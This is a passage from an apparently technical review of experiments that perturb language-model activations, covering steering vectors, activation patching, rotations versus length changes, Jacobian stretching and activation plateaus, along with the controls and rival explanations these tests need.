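where $\hat d$ is the direction scaled to length one. The natural difference between two runs is another yardstick. The steering vectors that Shih and colleagues tested were 77 times as long as the median natural difference in a Qwen model and 26 times as long in a Llama model. When they shortened the vectors to the natural length, almost nothing remained of the effect.

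A perturbation test works best with several strengths, because small pushes show the local response that the Jacobian describes, while only a larger one can carry the state out of its basin. Rounding limits how small a push can be. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which a value near 100 can change only in steps of 0.5. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, this kind of rounding made one planned comparison impossible.

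Finally, the researcher can fix the text that follows the push or let the model generate it. If the text is fixed, any difference between the runs at later tokens must have come through the cache. If the model generates it, the difference may also have come through changed words. Loos and Eberle used both designs. They sampled 20 answers per prompt to count how often a behaviour occurred, and they fixed the answer when they swapped the cache one token at a time. Fixing the text isolates the cache's effect, but it also overrides the model's own choice of word at every step, which may hide the change in behaviour the researcher is looking for.

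### Measures of return

Let $h_t$ be the activation in the reference run and $h'_t$ the activation in the perturbed run, where $t$ counts layers or tokens after the push. Their difference is $\delta_t = h'_t - h_t$, and $\delta_0$ is the push itself. Researchers use five main measures:

- Absolute distance, $\|\delta_t\|$.
- Relative distance, $\|\delta_t\| / \|h_t\|$, which expresses the displacement as a share of the stream.
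- Cosine, $h_t\cdot h'_t / (\|h_t\|\,\|h'_t\|)$, which compares directions and ignores lengths.
- The component along the original displacement, $\delta_t\cdot\delta_0/\|\delta_0\|$, which shows how much of the push itself is left.
- Divergence between output distributions, usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $\sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{P'(v)}$, where $P$ and $P'$ are the two runs' probabilities for each possible next token $v$.

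Direction is worth measuring separately because most current models normalise an activation before each layer uses it. The next computation therefore depends far more on the activation's direction than on its length, as *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) notes.

The measures can disagree even about a single step. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* splits the displacement at a later layer into a part along the earlier displacement and a part $r$ at right angles to it:

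$$\delta_b = (1+q)\,\delta_a + r, \qquad \frac{\|\delta_b\|^2}{\|\delta_a\|^2} = (1+q)^2 + \rho^2,$$

where $\rho = \|r\|/\|\delta_a\|$. With $q=-0.5$ and $\rho=1$, half of the original push has gone, but the total distance has grown by 12%.

The size of the output divergence also does not reliably show whether the model will write a different word. Suppose the two most likely tokens have probabilities of 51% and 49% in the reference run, and the push reverses them. The KL divergence is 0.0008, but a model that always picks the most likely token now writes a different word. If a push instead lowers the top token from 99% to 60% and gives the rest to one other token, the divergence is about 0.46, but the model writes the same word.

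Experiments also show that measures of a perturbation's effect can disagree. Vardhan and Teja compared rotating an activation with changing its length by the same distance. At a distance of 5, rotation raised the model's prediction loss (its average error in predicting the next token) by 3.76, compared with 0.70 for the change of length. But on a test of subject–verb agreement, the change of length lowered accuracy by 20.4 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for rotation. In an experiment on Gemma 4 31B in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, copying the last token's activation at layer 38 from the original question into a reworded one brought the two runs closer together at layer 45 but corrected only 4 of 24 wrong answers.

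### What to expect without special dynamics

Since each layer adds its output $f_\ell(h_\ell)$ to the stream, a small displacement $d$ of $h_\ell$ becomes, one layer later,

$$d + f_\ell(h_\ell+d) - f_\ell(h_\ell) \approx (I+J)\,d,$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian of $f_\ell$ and the identity matrix $I$ copies the displacement forward. If the layer does not respond to $d$, then $Jd=0$ and the displacement passes on in full. Persistence across layers is the default, so it is no evidence of a memory.

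*Chaos in reason* (2026) gives the new length:

$$\|(I+J)d\|^2 = \|d\|^2 + \|Jd\|^2 + 2\,d^{\top}Jd .$$

The displacement shrinks only if the last term is negative and larger in magnitude than $\|Jd\|^2$, which means the layer has to write a vector that points against the push.

Meanwhile, the residual stream vector gets longer with depth. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) explains that if $L$ layers each add an independent vector of length one, the sum has a length of about $\sqrt L$. According to *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026), the length can instead grow exponentially with depth, because each layer can scale up what it adds and these gains multiply.

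Suppose we add a push of length 10 at right angles to a stream of length 50, and 30 more layers lengthen the stream to 200. In one case, the layers do not respond to the push. In another, each layer responds by adding a vector of length 2 at right angles to the stream, the push and all earlier responses, so the squared length of the displacement rises from 100 to $100 + 30\times 4 = 220$.

| Measure | At the push | 30 layers later, no response | 30 layers later, sideways responses |
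|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute distance | 10 | 10 | 14.8 |
| Relative distance | 20% | 5% | 7.4% |
| Cosine | 0.981 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Component along the push | 10 | 10 | 10 |

In both cases, the relative distance falls and the cosine approaches 1 even though no layer corrects anything, so a plot of either measure alone cannot establish an attractor. The dilution still has an effect, because a 5% displacement rotates the next layer's input less than a 20% displacement does, and this may explain why a push barely affects the output. To test whether the layers oppose the push, a researcher can compare each later activation with the reference activation plus the original push, which is the result expected from the identity term alone. By this standard, dilution alone cannot explain the decay that Hahami and colleagues measured along their added vector, but it might explain the rise of the cosine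 in the same experiment.

If a push only lengthens the activation, normalisation removes the extra length from the next layer's input, so that layer computes nearly the same output. The residual connection still carries the extra length forward. This affects later layers, because adding the same output to a longer vector changes its direction less.

Dilution may be strongest in the first half of a model. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that the contributions of Llama 3.1 70B's layers relative to the residual stream drop sharply near the middle of the model and stay small until the last few layers. A late layer that adds little to the stream can do little to cancel a large displacement.

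Across tokens, by contrast, a perturbation does not persist by default at the layer where it was made. With fixed text, every position starts from the embedding of its own token, the vector that the model assigns to that token before any layer has run. Suppose we edit the activation that leaves layer 12 at token 100. At token 101, all activations up to and including layer 12 are identical to those in the reference run. A researcher who measures at layer 12 will therefore see a complete and immediate return, which is uninformative because it happens whatever the model's weights are. A difference can appear only from layer 13 on, where attention can draw on the altered keys and values of token 100.

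These cache entries do not fade, but their influence on later tokens may. An attention head, one of the units within a layer that each compute their own attention weights, might spread its weight evenly over all tokens so far. It would then give the altered entry for token 100 a weight of 1/101 at token 101 and 1/1,000 at token 1,000, so the entry's influence would fall by a factor of about ten without any forgetting. Another head, whose queries keep matching the key of token 100, could hold the influence constant. A lasting shift may therefore mean that later tokens keep drawing on the altered entry, without passing any state along. Restoring the original entries after, say, 50 tokens would test whether state is being passed along. If the shift survives, the later tokens' own entries must be carrying it.

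In generated text, a single near-tie in probability between two words can make the runs diverge permanently. If the model samples its words, the comparison should also include pairs of unperturbed runs with different random seeds.

### From outcome to explanation

Each outcome of a test suggests a hypothesis about the dynamics, but each also has at least one ordinary explanation.

| Outcome | Hypothesis it supports | Strongest rival explanation | A test that can separate them |
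|---|---|---|---|
| Return | The state has an attractor, and the model's own dynamics cancel the push | A growing stream dilutes the push, or new tokens and unpatched positions overwrite it | Measure the component along the push, above the edited layer, and vary the surrounding context |
| Lasting shift | The model has a persistent state, such as a position on a line attractor | The residual stream copies the push forward, or later tokens keep drawing on the same altered cache entry | Remove the vector or restore the cache entries later, and see whether the shift survives |
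| Growth | Nearby trajectories separate, with a positive Lyapunov exponent | The amplification is temporary, the whole stream is growing, or one changed word has altered the text | Use relative distance, follow the run for longer and fix the text |
| Jump to another state | The push carried the state across the edge of a basin | An oversized edit drives the output directly or breaks the computation | Vary the strength, use natural-sized patches and look for a common end state |

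A jump is the most persuasive outcome if the state returns after weak pushes, ends near the same new state after any push above some threshold, and stays there once the push is gone. Shih and colleagues tested the last of these conditions by adding a steering vector at one layer and subtracting it at a later one. If the model had quickly converted the vector into a self-sustaining state, the effect should have survived the subtraction. Early subtraction eliminated the effect, which survived only when they subtracted the vector late in the network, at depths where comparison vectors also began to change the answer.

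### Controls

The easiest control to run is a sham edit. The researcher runs the full editing procedure but replaces an activation with itself, or adds a vector at zero strength. The result should match the reference run, and if it doesn't, the software is causing the difference. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes such a zero-strength run, which also measures any drift between the software that produced the original answers and the software used for editing. The model picked the most likely token at every step, so sampling could not add differences.

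Comparing a push with random pushes of the same length shows whether its direction matters. In one experiment on Qwen3-32B, *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* took reworded questions that the model had answered wrongly and moved the last token's activation halfway toward its value for the original wording. This corrected 51.4% of the answers, while random pushes of the same length corrected 2.8%.

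Random directions are a weak control on their own because they resemble little that the model normally computes. In the Qwen model that Shih and colleagues tested, the steering vector for a grammar task produced 54% of the reference effect, and a random vector of the same length produced 18%. Three other meaningful directions of that length, including the steering vector for a different task, produced 61% to 67%. Without these additional comparisons, the effect would have looked specific to the task. In their Llama model, by contrast, none of the comparison directions had nearly as large an effect as the steering vector.

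A stricter control takes its direction from a donor, such as another position in the same prompt or another rewording of the same question. A donor from the same prompt has the same topic and format, so topic and format cannot explain a difference in effect between the two pushes.

Even then, equal length may not make the comparison fair. A push that points toward the reference activation reduces the distance to it by construction. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* handles this with a mirrored direction. If $e$ is the unit vector toward the reference activation and $u$ is the donor direction, the mirrored direction is

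$$u' = 2(e\cdot u)\,e - u .$$

A push along $u'$ has the same length as a push along $u$ and ends equally close to the reference, but it deviates to the opposite side. When the donors came from a different type of rewording, pushes along $u'$ reduced the later distance more than pushes along $u$ in 38 of 48 cases. This counts against the idea that directions from real donors are especially good at restoring the state.

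Each direction of change also needs its own baseline, because random perturbations can correct wrong answers more often than they spoil right ones. In another experiment, the same team used pairs of rewordings of one question, where Qwen3-32B had answered one rewording correctly and the other wrongly. They applied to each rewording the sideways direction $r/\|r\|$ of the other's displacement. This corrected 75.0% of the wrong answers and spoiled 34.1% of the right ones, while matched random directions corrected about 38.6% and spoiled only about 1.1%. Subtracting these baselines leaves nearly equal effects of about 36 and 33 percentage points, although the raw correction rate was more than twice the raw spoiling rate. For steering toward a concept, *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* also requires that the direction for a control concept shift the preference the opposite way.

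### States the model would never reach

All these comparisons assume that the edited model still works as it normally does. Makelov and colleagues showed how this assumption can fail in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). They considered directions that combine a disconnected part, which varies between inputs but has no effect on the output, with a dormant part, which could affect the output but normally does not vary.

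Tanyel and Ayvaz give a two-dimensional version. Two inputs differ by $\Delta=(1,0)$, and the output depends only on the second coordinate, so patching the whole activation doesn't change it. Patching only along the diagonal $u=(1,1)/\sqrt2$ moves the activation by $(u\cdot\Delta)\,u = (\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. This changes the output by $\tfrac12$, because the patch moves the second coordinate even though the two inputs don't differ in it.

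Other researchers dispute how Makelov and colleagues applied this idea to a real model, but the arithmetic suggests comparing the effect of patching one direction with the effect of patching the whole activation. Patching the whole activation gives the effect of the natural difference, so any larger effect needs another explanation. In the film-review example, patching a single direction trained to change the answer moved it three times as far as patching the whole activation did. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most such excesses to the training objective, which rewards larger effects.

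Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that unnatural states are common. They tested three popular techniques: adding a difference of averages, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, and patching a learned part of the activation. All three produced activations that were further from natural ones than natural activations were from each other. Some of this divergence is harmless. For example, if the later computation depends only on the sign of a coordinate, changing that coordinate from 2 to 3 doesn't affect the result, even though it may create a combination the model has never produced.

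Other divergence activates what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways, as a toy circuit shows. Inputs of class A produce the activations $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$, and inputs of class B produce $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$. One unit in the next layer outputs $x_1+x_2-x_3-x_4$ if this is positive and zero otherwise, so it outputs zero for all four natural activations. The difference between the class averages is $(0.5,\,0.5,\,0,\,-0.5)$, and adding it to $(0,0,1,0)$ gives $(0.5,\,0.5,\,1,\,-0.5)$. The unit now outputs 0.5, which alone switches the decision from B to A. The experiment would seem to confirm that the added direction carries the class, but the circuit does not use this unit to classify natural inputs. When Grant and colleagues restricted the edited state to mixtures of natural class-A activations, the unit output zero again and the decision no longer switched.

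They also extended the circuit so that the same edit had no visible effect in one context and changed the decision in another. A push that seems harmless on one prompt therefore needs testing on others. In a recovery test, a normally silent unit might cancel the push, which could be mistaken for an attractor, or amplify it, which could be mistaken for instability.

Perturbations can be designed to stay closer to natural activations. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares adding a straight vector with moving along a curved surface fitted to the model's activations. If natural activations lie on a circle, for example, the straight line between two of them leaves the circle, while the arc stays on it. Grant and colleagues instead trained their patches to resemble natural activations with the intended content. In a small synthetic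 test, this reduced the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007 with no loss of accuracy. They caution that a smaller divergence lowers the risk of hidden pathways but does not rule them out.

Patching whole activations avoids mismatched parts within one vector, but the patched position can still be inconsistent with its unpatched surroundings. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that patching only the adjective and the verb at layer 14 of Pythia-410M, which mixes two ordinary runs, had 120% of the effect on the answer that switching the entire input had. Patching every position would remove the inconsistency, but the perturbed run would then become the other run, with none of the original context left to pull it back.

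## Perturbing the residual stream between layers

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts looked for an attractor across layers by shifting the state of Llama 3.1 8B to new positions and tracking where the next layers moved it. They first recorded the activation at the last token of each of 1,000 short Wikipedia passages, before the attention step and before the MLP in every layer, which gives 64 steps per passage. They then pooled these activations and computed the first two principal components, the directions along which they vary most. In the plane of these components, the passages follow similar paths from the first layer to the last.

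### Teleporting the state

The perturbation replaces an activation with a point from a grid on this plane, typically 10 by 10 points. For a grid point with coordinates $(z_1,z_2)$, the new activation is

$$x=\mu+z_1v_1+z_2v_2,$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two components and $\mu$ is the average of all recorded activations. Fernando and Guitchounts inserted it before the attention step of layer 0, 7, 15, 23 or 31. The prompt was always the same, a line from the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They followed each state over the next 12 steps, or six layers, and compared its path with the unperturbed one.

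Runs perturbed at layers 7, 15 and 23 stayed closer to the unperturbed run, and varied less, than runs perturbed at layers 0 and 31. Perturbing layer 0 often left the state far from the unperturbed run, and perturbing layer 31 caused an even larger deviation. Fernando and Guitchounts concluded that the model may correct errors through its own dynamics.

The failure to recover at layer 31 is uninformative because only one attention step and one MLP remained to bring the state back. Layer 31 is the last of the model's 32 layers, counting from zero.

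Their accounts also differ on where recovery happens. The results section of *Transformer Dynamics* places it in the middle layers, but the abstract places it in the "lower layers". In a later conference abstract, Fernando and Guitchounts report a pull toward the initial states at layers 0 and 7, and movement at later layers that does not return to the original positions. They call the result preliminary. Layer 7 is the only layer where both descriptions report recovery. They also mention similar preliminary results for Gemma 2, without showing the data.

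The replacement activation keeps two components and sets the other 4,094 dimensions to their average. Even moving the activation to a grid point exactly on the unperturbed path is therefore a large perturbation, because it erases nearly everything the model had computed at that token, yet the plot shows no displacement. A run that rejoins the path in the plane may also still be far from it in the other dimensions. A useful control would replace the activation with its own two-component reconstruction and measure how much the later layers change. Fernando and Guitchounts acknowledge that teleporting may not reflect how the model responds to subtler changes, and suggest adding noise or swapping activations between inputs.

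With a single prompt, it is also unclear whether the state returns to that prompt's own path or to the average path of all prompts. The components were computed from all layers pooled together, so they probably capture mainly how layers differ from one another, and those differences are much the same for every prompt. A state that moved toward the average path would therefore look as if it had recovered the prompt's own path.

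### The same picture without an attractor

If each layer adds the same vector to a displaced state as to the unperturbed one, all grid points move in parallel, and dilution makes the unchanged gaps between them look small. States that start behind the unperturbed one also move toward its starting position, although nothing pulls them there.

Testing states that start ahead of the unperturbed one could help distinguish an attractor from a common drift. An attractor would slow these states down or turn them back, while a common drift would carry them forward without slowing them. The conference abstract describes systematic movement at later layers that is not toward the original positions, as would be expected from a common drift.

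The size of the push might make recovery differ between layers, which a drift alone would not do. Activations in Llama grow with depth, so a grid of fixed width gives a much larger push relative to the stream at layer 0 than at layer 15. The average $\mu$ also includes the large activations of late layers, which makes the replacement even less natural at layer 0.

*Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics* (2026) reconstructs the layers' updates in similar low-dimensional spaces for four smaller models, two GPT-2 and two Pythia. Of 111 candidate directions that the update would leave nearly unchanged, 91 were saddles, 11 repelled nearby states and 9 attracted them. These estimates are also approximate, but they make a general pull toward stable states unlikely.

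By some measures, activations do move back toward their original course after an early push. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) describes an experiment on ten models that rotated the part of the activation most closely tied to the next prediction, about an eighth of the way through each model. The rotation averaged 101.7 degrees, and later layers partly undid it. On varied prompts, the remaining deviation was as large as about 30 degrees in GPT-OSS 120B, an open OpenAI model. Dilution alone could produce such a fall. If later layers added 20 times the component's original length along its original direction, the angle would drop from 101.7 to about 3 degrees.

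### Layers that stretch pushes more during training

Farid measured what the layers do to very small pushes. The models were Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, with 6 and 12 layers, whose developers published copies of the weights from throughout training. For eight prompts of 16 tokens each, Farid computed the Jacobian of every layer over all positions together, and from it $\sigma_\ell$, the largest factor by which layer $\ell$ stretches any small push. The relative exponent

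$$\tilde\Lambda_\ell=\log\sigma_\ell-\log\frac{\|x^{\ell+1}\|}{\|x^\ell\|}$$

subtracts the growth of the stream itself, so a positive value means that the push grows faster than the stream. Farid also computed the exponent $\Lambda$ of the whole stack of $L$ layers, without this subtraction, and the coherence

$$\kappa=\frac{\log\sigma_{\max}(J_{L-1}\cdots J_0)}{\sum_\ell\log\sigma_\ell}.$$

A coherence of 1 means that each layer passes its most stretched direction on to the direction that the next layer stretches most.

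| | Pythia-70M, untrained | Pythia-70M, trained | Pythia-160M, untrained | Pythia-160M, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative exponent, average over layers | 0.75 | 2.32 | 0.59 | 2.17 |
| Exponent $\Lambda$ of the whole stack, per layer | 0.87 | about 1.1 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Coherence $\kappa$ | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

An exponent of 2.32 corresponds to a factor of about ten, and one of 0.75 to a factor of about two. Training therefore made the individual layers of Pythia-70M much more sensitive, and their exponents were still rising at the last checkpoint. But the exponent of the whole stack settled within the first 3% of training.

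Both can hold because the layers stretch different directions. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate of a push by 10 and leaves the second unchanged, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a stretching factor of 10, but no push grows by more than a factor of 10 over the two layers, and the coherence is 0.5. If both layers stretched the first coordinate, a push along it would grow by a factor of 100.

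Farid infers that the stretched directions of successive layers become less aligned during training. Coherence can also fall if alignment stays at chance but training concentrates the stretching in a few directions, since a layer that doubles every direction equally gives a coherence of 1 regardless of alignment. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) used exact Jacobians to compare the 64 leading output directions of each layer with the 64 leading input directions of the next. The overlap was near the chance level of about 1.6% in Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, and in OLMo it was already this low before training. In such a model, the stretching can change during training while the alignment stays at chance.

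These measurements imply that whether the stream returns after a push depends heavily on the push's direction. The largest stretching factor describes the most sensitive direction, and a push in another direction may shrink at the same layer. The stack as a whole does not contract every push, since in trained Pythia-70M, an exponent of 1.11 to 1.18 over six layers means that the most sensitive small push grows by a factor of roughly 800 to 1,200 in absolute length. Part of this increase may come from growth of the stream itself, which $\Lambda$ does not subtract. The tests used tiny pushes, short contexts and small models, so they do not predict what happens after a jump as large as teleportation.

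In larger models, too, a few directions dominate. Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the Jacobians of all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B and found an effective rank of 6.7 out of 4,096. Effective rank measures how many directions account for most of the combined stretching. A low value does not require the other directions to shrink, although they describe the result as only about seven directions surviving from the first layer to the last. For example, a matrix that multiplies one direction by 1,000 and leaves the other 4,095 unchanged has an effective rank of about 1.06.

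Their Jacobians offer limited support for recovery in the middle of the model. In layers 5 to 19 of Llama, only 17% to 30% of the average Jacobian's eigenvalues had magnitude above 1, fewer than in earlier or later layers. This fits the reported recovery at layers 7 and 15, but layer 23 is outside that range. They computed each Jacobian for a single token without context, which leaves out anything attention might restore from earlier positions.

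### Edits that work early and edits that work late

Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, measured how an edit affected the model's answer rather than later activations. They asked three models 144 calendar questions, such as what month comes two months after January, with one question for each combination of 12 months and 12 intervals. Llama 3.1 8B answered 95% correctly, Mistral 7B 85% and Qwen 2.5 7B 70%.

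Haim and McNamee edited one layer at a time in two ways. In the input edit, they took the token for the starting month, say January, and added the difference between the average activations for February and January at that layer. They made similar edits to the interval. In the output edit, they grouped the questions by the model's answer, averaged the activations at the last token within each group, and added the difference between two of these averages to the last token. They measured

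$$C=\big[z_{\text{after}}(\gamma')-z_{\text{after}}(\gamma)\big]-\big[z_{\text{before}}(\gamma')-z_{\text{before}}(\gamma)\big],$$

where $z$ is the score the model assigns to a month before converting scores into probabilities, $\gamma$ the old answer and $\gamma'$ the answer the edit aims for. If March leads April by 5 before the edit and April leads March by 1 after it, $C$ is 6.

Input edits had the larger effect in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and output edits did in the last third. Haim and McNamee define the phase-change point as the intermediate layer where the curves for the output edit and the interval edit are closest. As a check, they lightly smoothed the curves and found the layer where they cross. By this measure, the change points for months, days of the week and clock times agreed within 2.5% of the model's depth, which is less than one layer in a 32-layer model.

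The architecture guarantees that such curves cross in any model that can do the task. Every question ends with the same word, so before the first layer the activations at the last token are identical across questions and the output edit adds a zero vector. After the last attention step, an edit to the month token can no longer affect the answer. Only the location and sharpness of the crossing are therefore informative. The definition gives only the location, since two curves that crossed gradually would also have a closest point.

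Haim and McNamee interpret the crossing as a switch from processing context to forming a prediction. Much of the crossing may come from attention copying the month and the interval to the last token at about that depth. After that, an edit to the original has little effect on the answer, even if no layer has corrected the edit.

They also tested direction and length separately. In one version, they gave the activation the direction of the target average but kept its original length, and in another they changed only the length. Changing the direction worked for output edits in the late layers but hardly at all for input edits. Changing only the length had no systematic effect at any layer.

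The weak effect on inputs is puzzling because the original input edits worked. Each layer normalises its input, so those edits presumably also worked by changing the activation's direction. But the tests differ in more than length. The original edit adds the difference between two months to the token's own activation, while the directional edit replaces the activation's whole direction with an average one.

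### Rotations and length changes of equal size

Vardhan and Teja compared direction and length more directly by making both perturbations move the activation $h$ by the same distance $\delta$. They multiplied the length by $1\pm\delta/\|h\|$, or rotated the activation in a random direction by the angle

$$\theta=\arccos\!\left(1-\frac{\delta^2}{2\|h\|^2}\right).$$

For an activation of length 20, typical of the layers they perturbed, a distance of 5 is either a 25% change in length or a rotation of about 14 degrees. They perturbed every token in layers 8 to 15 of Pythia-410M and measured the increase in prediction loss on 281 sentences and the drop in accuracy on 200 pairs that test subject–verb agreement.

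| Distance | Loss increase, length | Loss increase, rotation | Accuracy drop in points, length | Accuracy drop in points, rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 | – | – |
| 5 | 0.70 | 3.76 | 20.4 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 3.26 | 7.06 | 33.5 | 12.4 |
| 15 | 4.60 | 7.72 | 36.0 | 22.1 |

Rotations damaged prediction more at every distance, by a factor of about 43 at the smallest distance and 1.4 at a distance of 20. The gap probably narrows because the damage approaches a ceiling. The loss was 4.1 without perturbation and about 11.9 after the largest rotations, which is worse than the loss of about 10.8 from guessing uniformly among the model's roughly 50,000 tokens.

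The averages are over five random seeds, and the differences are large compared with the variation between seeds. At a distance of 5, the standard errors of the two loss increases were 0.03 and 0.06. Only the perturbations changed between seeds, so this variation does not show how well the result generalises to other sentences or models.

The loss result held in Pythia-1.4B and OPT-1.3B, where rotations of distance 2 did 57 and 33 times as much damage as length changes. It reversed in TinyLlama-1.1B, where length changes did about five times as much damage as rotations at small distances. Vardhan and Teja suspect that the type of normalisation explains the reversal, because TinyLlama rescales activations without first subtracting their mean. Haim and McNamee found no effect of length in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, which use the same kind of normalisation, so this cannot be the whole explanation.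 However, Haim and McNamee made natural-sized length changes to one token at one layer, while Vardhan and Teja perturbed every token at eight layers. A distance of 2 may also be a larger share of an activation's length in TinyLlama than in Pythia.

To trace the damage, Vardhan and Teja left the perturbation in place but replaced the attention outputs with those from the unperturbed run. This recovered 28.4% of the loss caused by rotations and 15.2% of that caused by length changes. Restoring the normalised activations instead recovered 13.7% and 29.9%, respectively. Most of the damage remained after either repair. In OPT, restoring the attention outputs recovered more of the loss from length changes than from rotations.

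They attribute the effect on agreement to a link between an activation's length and the word's depth in the sentence's grammatical structure. The correlation was 0.14, which accounts for only 2% of the variance, and changing the lengths reduced it to 0.04. Losing most of this link may contribute to the loss of accuracy, but it is a weak explanation for a drop of 20 points.

After the pushing stopped, the model amplified length changes almost as much as rotations, by a factor of 3.1 compared with 3.4. The large gap between their displacements arose during the pushing, and the pushes alone could account for it. Eight pushes of length 5 add up to about 14 if their directions are independent and to 40 if they all point the same way. The displacements at layer 15 were close to these values, at 12.7 for length changes and 35.9 for rotations.

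### Whether the effect of an edit depends on depth

The best evidence that depth matters comes from Haim and McNamee, who edited single layers throughout three models and found the same pattern in three tasks. The effect of depth also depends on the token position. Hahami and colleagues found that late injections failed, for example at layer 20 of Llama, and attribute this to later layers washing them out. But in a closely related Llama model, Haim and McNamee found that late edits were the effective ones at the last token, so lateness alone cannot explain the failure. Late injections into earlier text may fail because attention has already copied the relevant information from it.

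How the size of the displacement changes with depth differs between studies. *Chaos in reason* reports that a small push grows in the first few layers and shrinks in the last ones, but in Pythia-410M, displacements kept growing up to the last layer. Vardhan and Teja recovered 25.0% of the damage from rotations when they restored attention in layers 12 to 15, compared with 6.4% for layers 8 to 11, but the later layers had received more pushes. They did not compare different ranges of perturbed layers.

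To isolate the effect of depth, an experiment would have to keep constant the token position, the size of the edit relative to the stream, and the number of later layers available to measure recovery. The teleportation experiment kept the position constant, but the relative size of its pushes changed with depth, and pushes at layer 31 left almost no layers in which to measure recovery. Haim and McNamee made edits that scaled naturally with each layer, but they measured only the answer. An edit to the month token that no longer changes the answer may still displace that token's activation through the last layer.

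## Why many perturbations have little effect

A language model can give the same answer after a perturbation even if its internal state does not recover. Suppose the state consists of two numbers and the output depends only on the first. Perturbing the second number never changes the output, however long the perturbation persists. An unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence for an attractor. At least three other mechanisms can also keep the answer the same: real activations may lie in regions where the output hardly varies, the layers may erase small disturbances as noise, or other components may compensate for one that a researcher has removed.

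### Regions where the output barely changes

In their *Interim research report* (2024), Heimersheim and Mendel rotated activations near the start of GPT-2 small in random directions while keeping their length constant. The model's predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, which moves an activation by 68% of its length. They call this insensitive zone an activation plateau. They found no plateau when they started from artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution.

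They had expected plateaus because they suspected that models correct errors in their activations. One reader replied that any model that works well should have plateaus. Similar texts usually require similar predictions, so a trained model has to tolerate small changes near real activations, but training doesn't require this near artificial ones. Also, rotating a GPT-2 small activation by 40 degrees in a random direction scales everything already in the activation to 77% of its strength and typically adds only about 2% of the activation's length along any given direction.

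Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved between two real activations instead. They recorded the last token's activation after the first layer for each of two prompts, giving activations $A$ and $B$. For 50 values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, they replaced $A$ with $A+\alpha(B-A)$ in the run on the first prompt and measured the distance $d(\alpha)$ from the unperturbed run after the last layer. If the layers responded in proportion to the perturbation, $d(\alpha)$ would rise in a straight line.

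The curve for two sentences about a house, ending in "was very" and "was in", was flat at both ends with a jump near the middle. The curve for two sentences ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust" was nearly straight. Janiak and colleagues infer that the first pair lies in two stable regions with a sharp boundary between them, while the second pair shares one region. They also tested OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 1,000 pairs of unrelated book excerpts, and the jump was steeper in larger models. It also became steeper during training, and untrained models gave nearly straight lines.

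These curves show $d(\alpha)/d(1)$, the distance as a share of the final distance between the two prompts. This ratio can fall while the displacement grows. Suppose the activations for $A$ and $B$ are 10 apart after the first layer and a mixture is 2 away from $A$, a ratio of 20%. If the two prompts end up 200 apart and the mixture ends up 10 away from $A$, the ratio has fallen to 5%, but the displacement has grown fivefold.

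Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, traced how the flat regions form in GPT-2 Large. They measured the relative distance to the two reference runs at every layer after the push. The plateaus became flatter and the boundary sharper with each layer, and early layers contributed more than late ones. They then froze the output of either the attention blocks or the MLPs at its average over all the mixtures. Freezing the MLPs eliminated the plateaus, while freezing attention made little difference. The plateaus also survived almost unchanged in a version of the model without normalisation, so normalisation alone cannot explain them.

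Shinkle and Heimersheim describe the mixtures as being pulled toward the two reference runs. But their measure is also a ratio, and they note that two states can be far apart and still have the same relative distance to both references.

Later work has found similar patterns in newer models. Janiak and colleagues described Gemma as an exception, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) report plateaus in Gemma 2 9B in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. They rotated activations instead of mixing two of them, so either the method or the model version could explain the difference.

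Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, go further and describe the regions as attracting. They drew circles through pairs of real activations, ran every point through several layers and measured how fast the output changed with the angle. In Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B, it changed slowly near each real activation and quickly between them. Pairs of artificial activations with similar statistics lacked this fast zone. The peak in speed was higher for a randomly chosen real pair than for a randomly chosen artificial one between 94% and 99.6% of the time, depending on the model.

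The fast zone shows that the layers separate real activations from each other, but it does not show that a displaced activation returns, because "slow" only means slower than the surroundings. If a slow zone doubled the distance between two neighbouring points and a fast zone multiplied it by twenty, the plot would look the same as if the slow zone had pulled them together.

The team's length measurements are better evidence of correction. The stream normally lengthens with depth, but artificial activations shrank at many layers, so those layers must have written vectors pointing against them. In later layers, they grew at rates closer to those of real activations. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as a move toward more natural states. But an activation can acquire a normal growth rate without becoming normal in other respects, and an artificial activation has no reference run of its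 own to return to.

The regions help predict the output. Finlayson and colleagues steered English web text toward Chinese, choosing a strength for each activation that moved it into the slow zone on the Chinese side. The model's most likely next token was then Chinese 77.9% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the best fixed strength they had found on other text.

### Cleaning up interference

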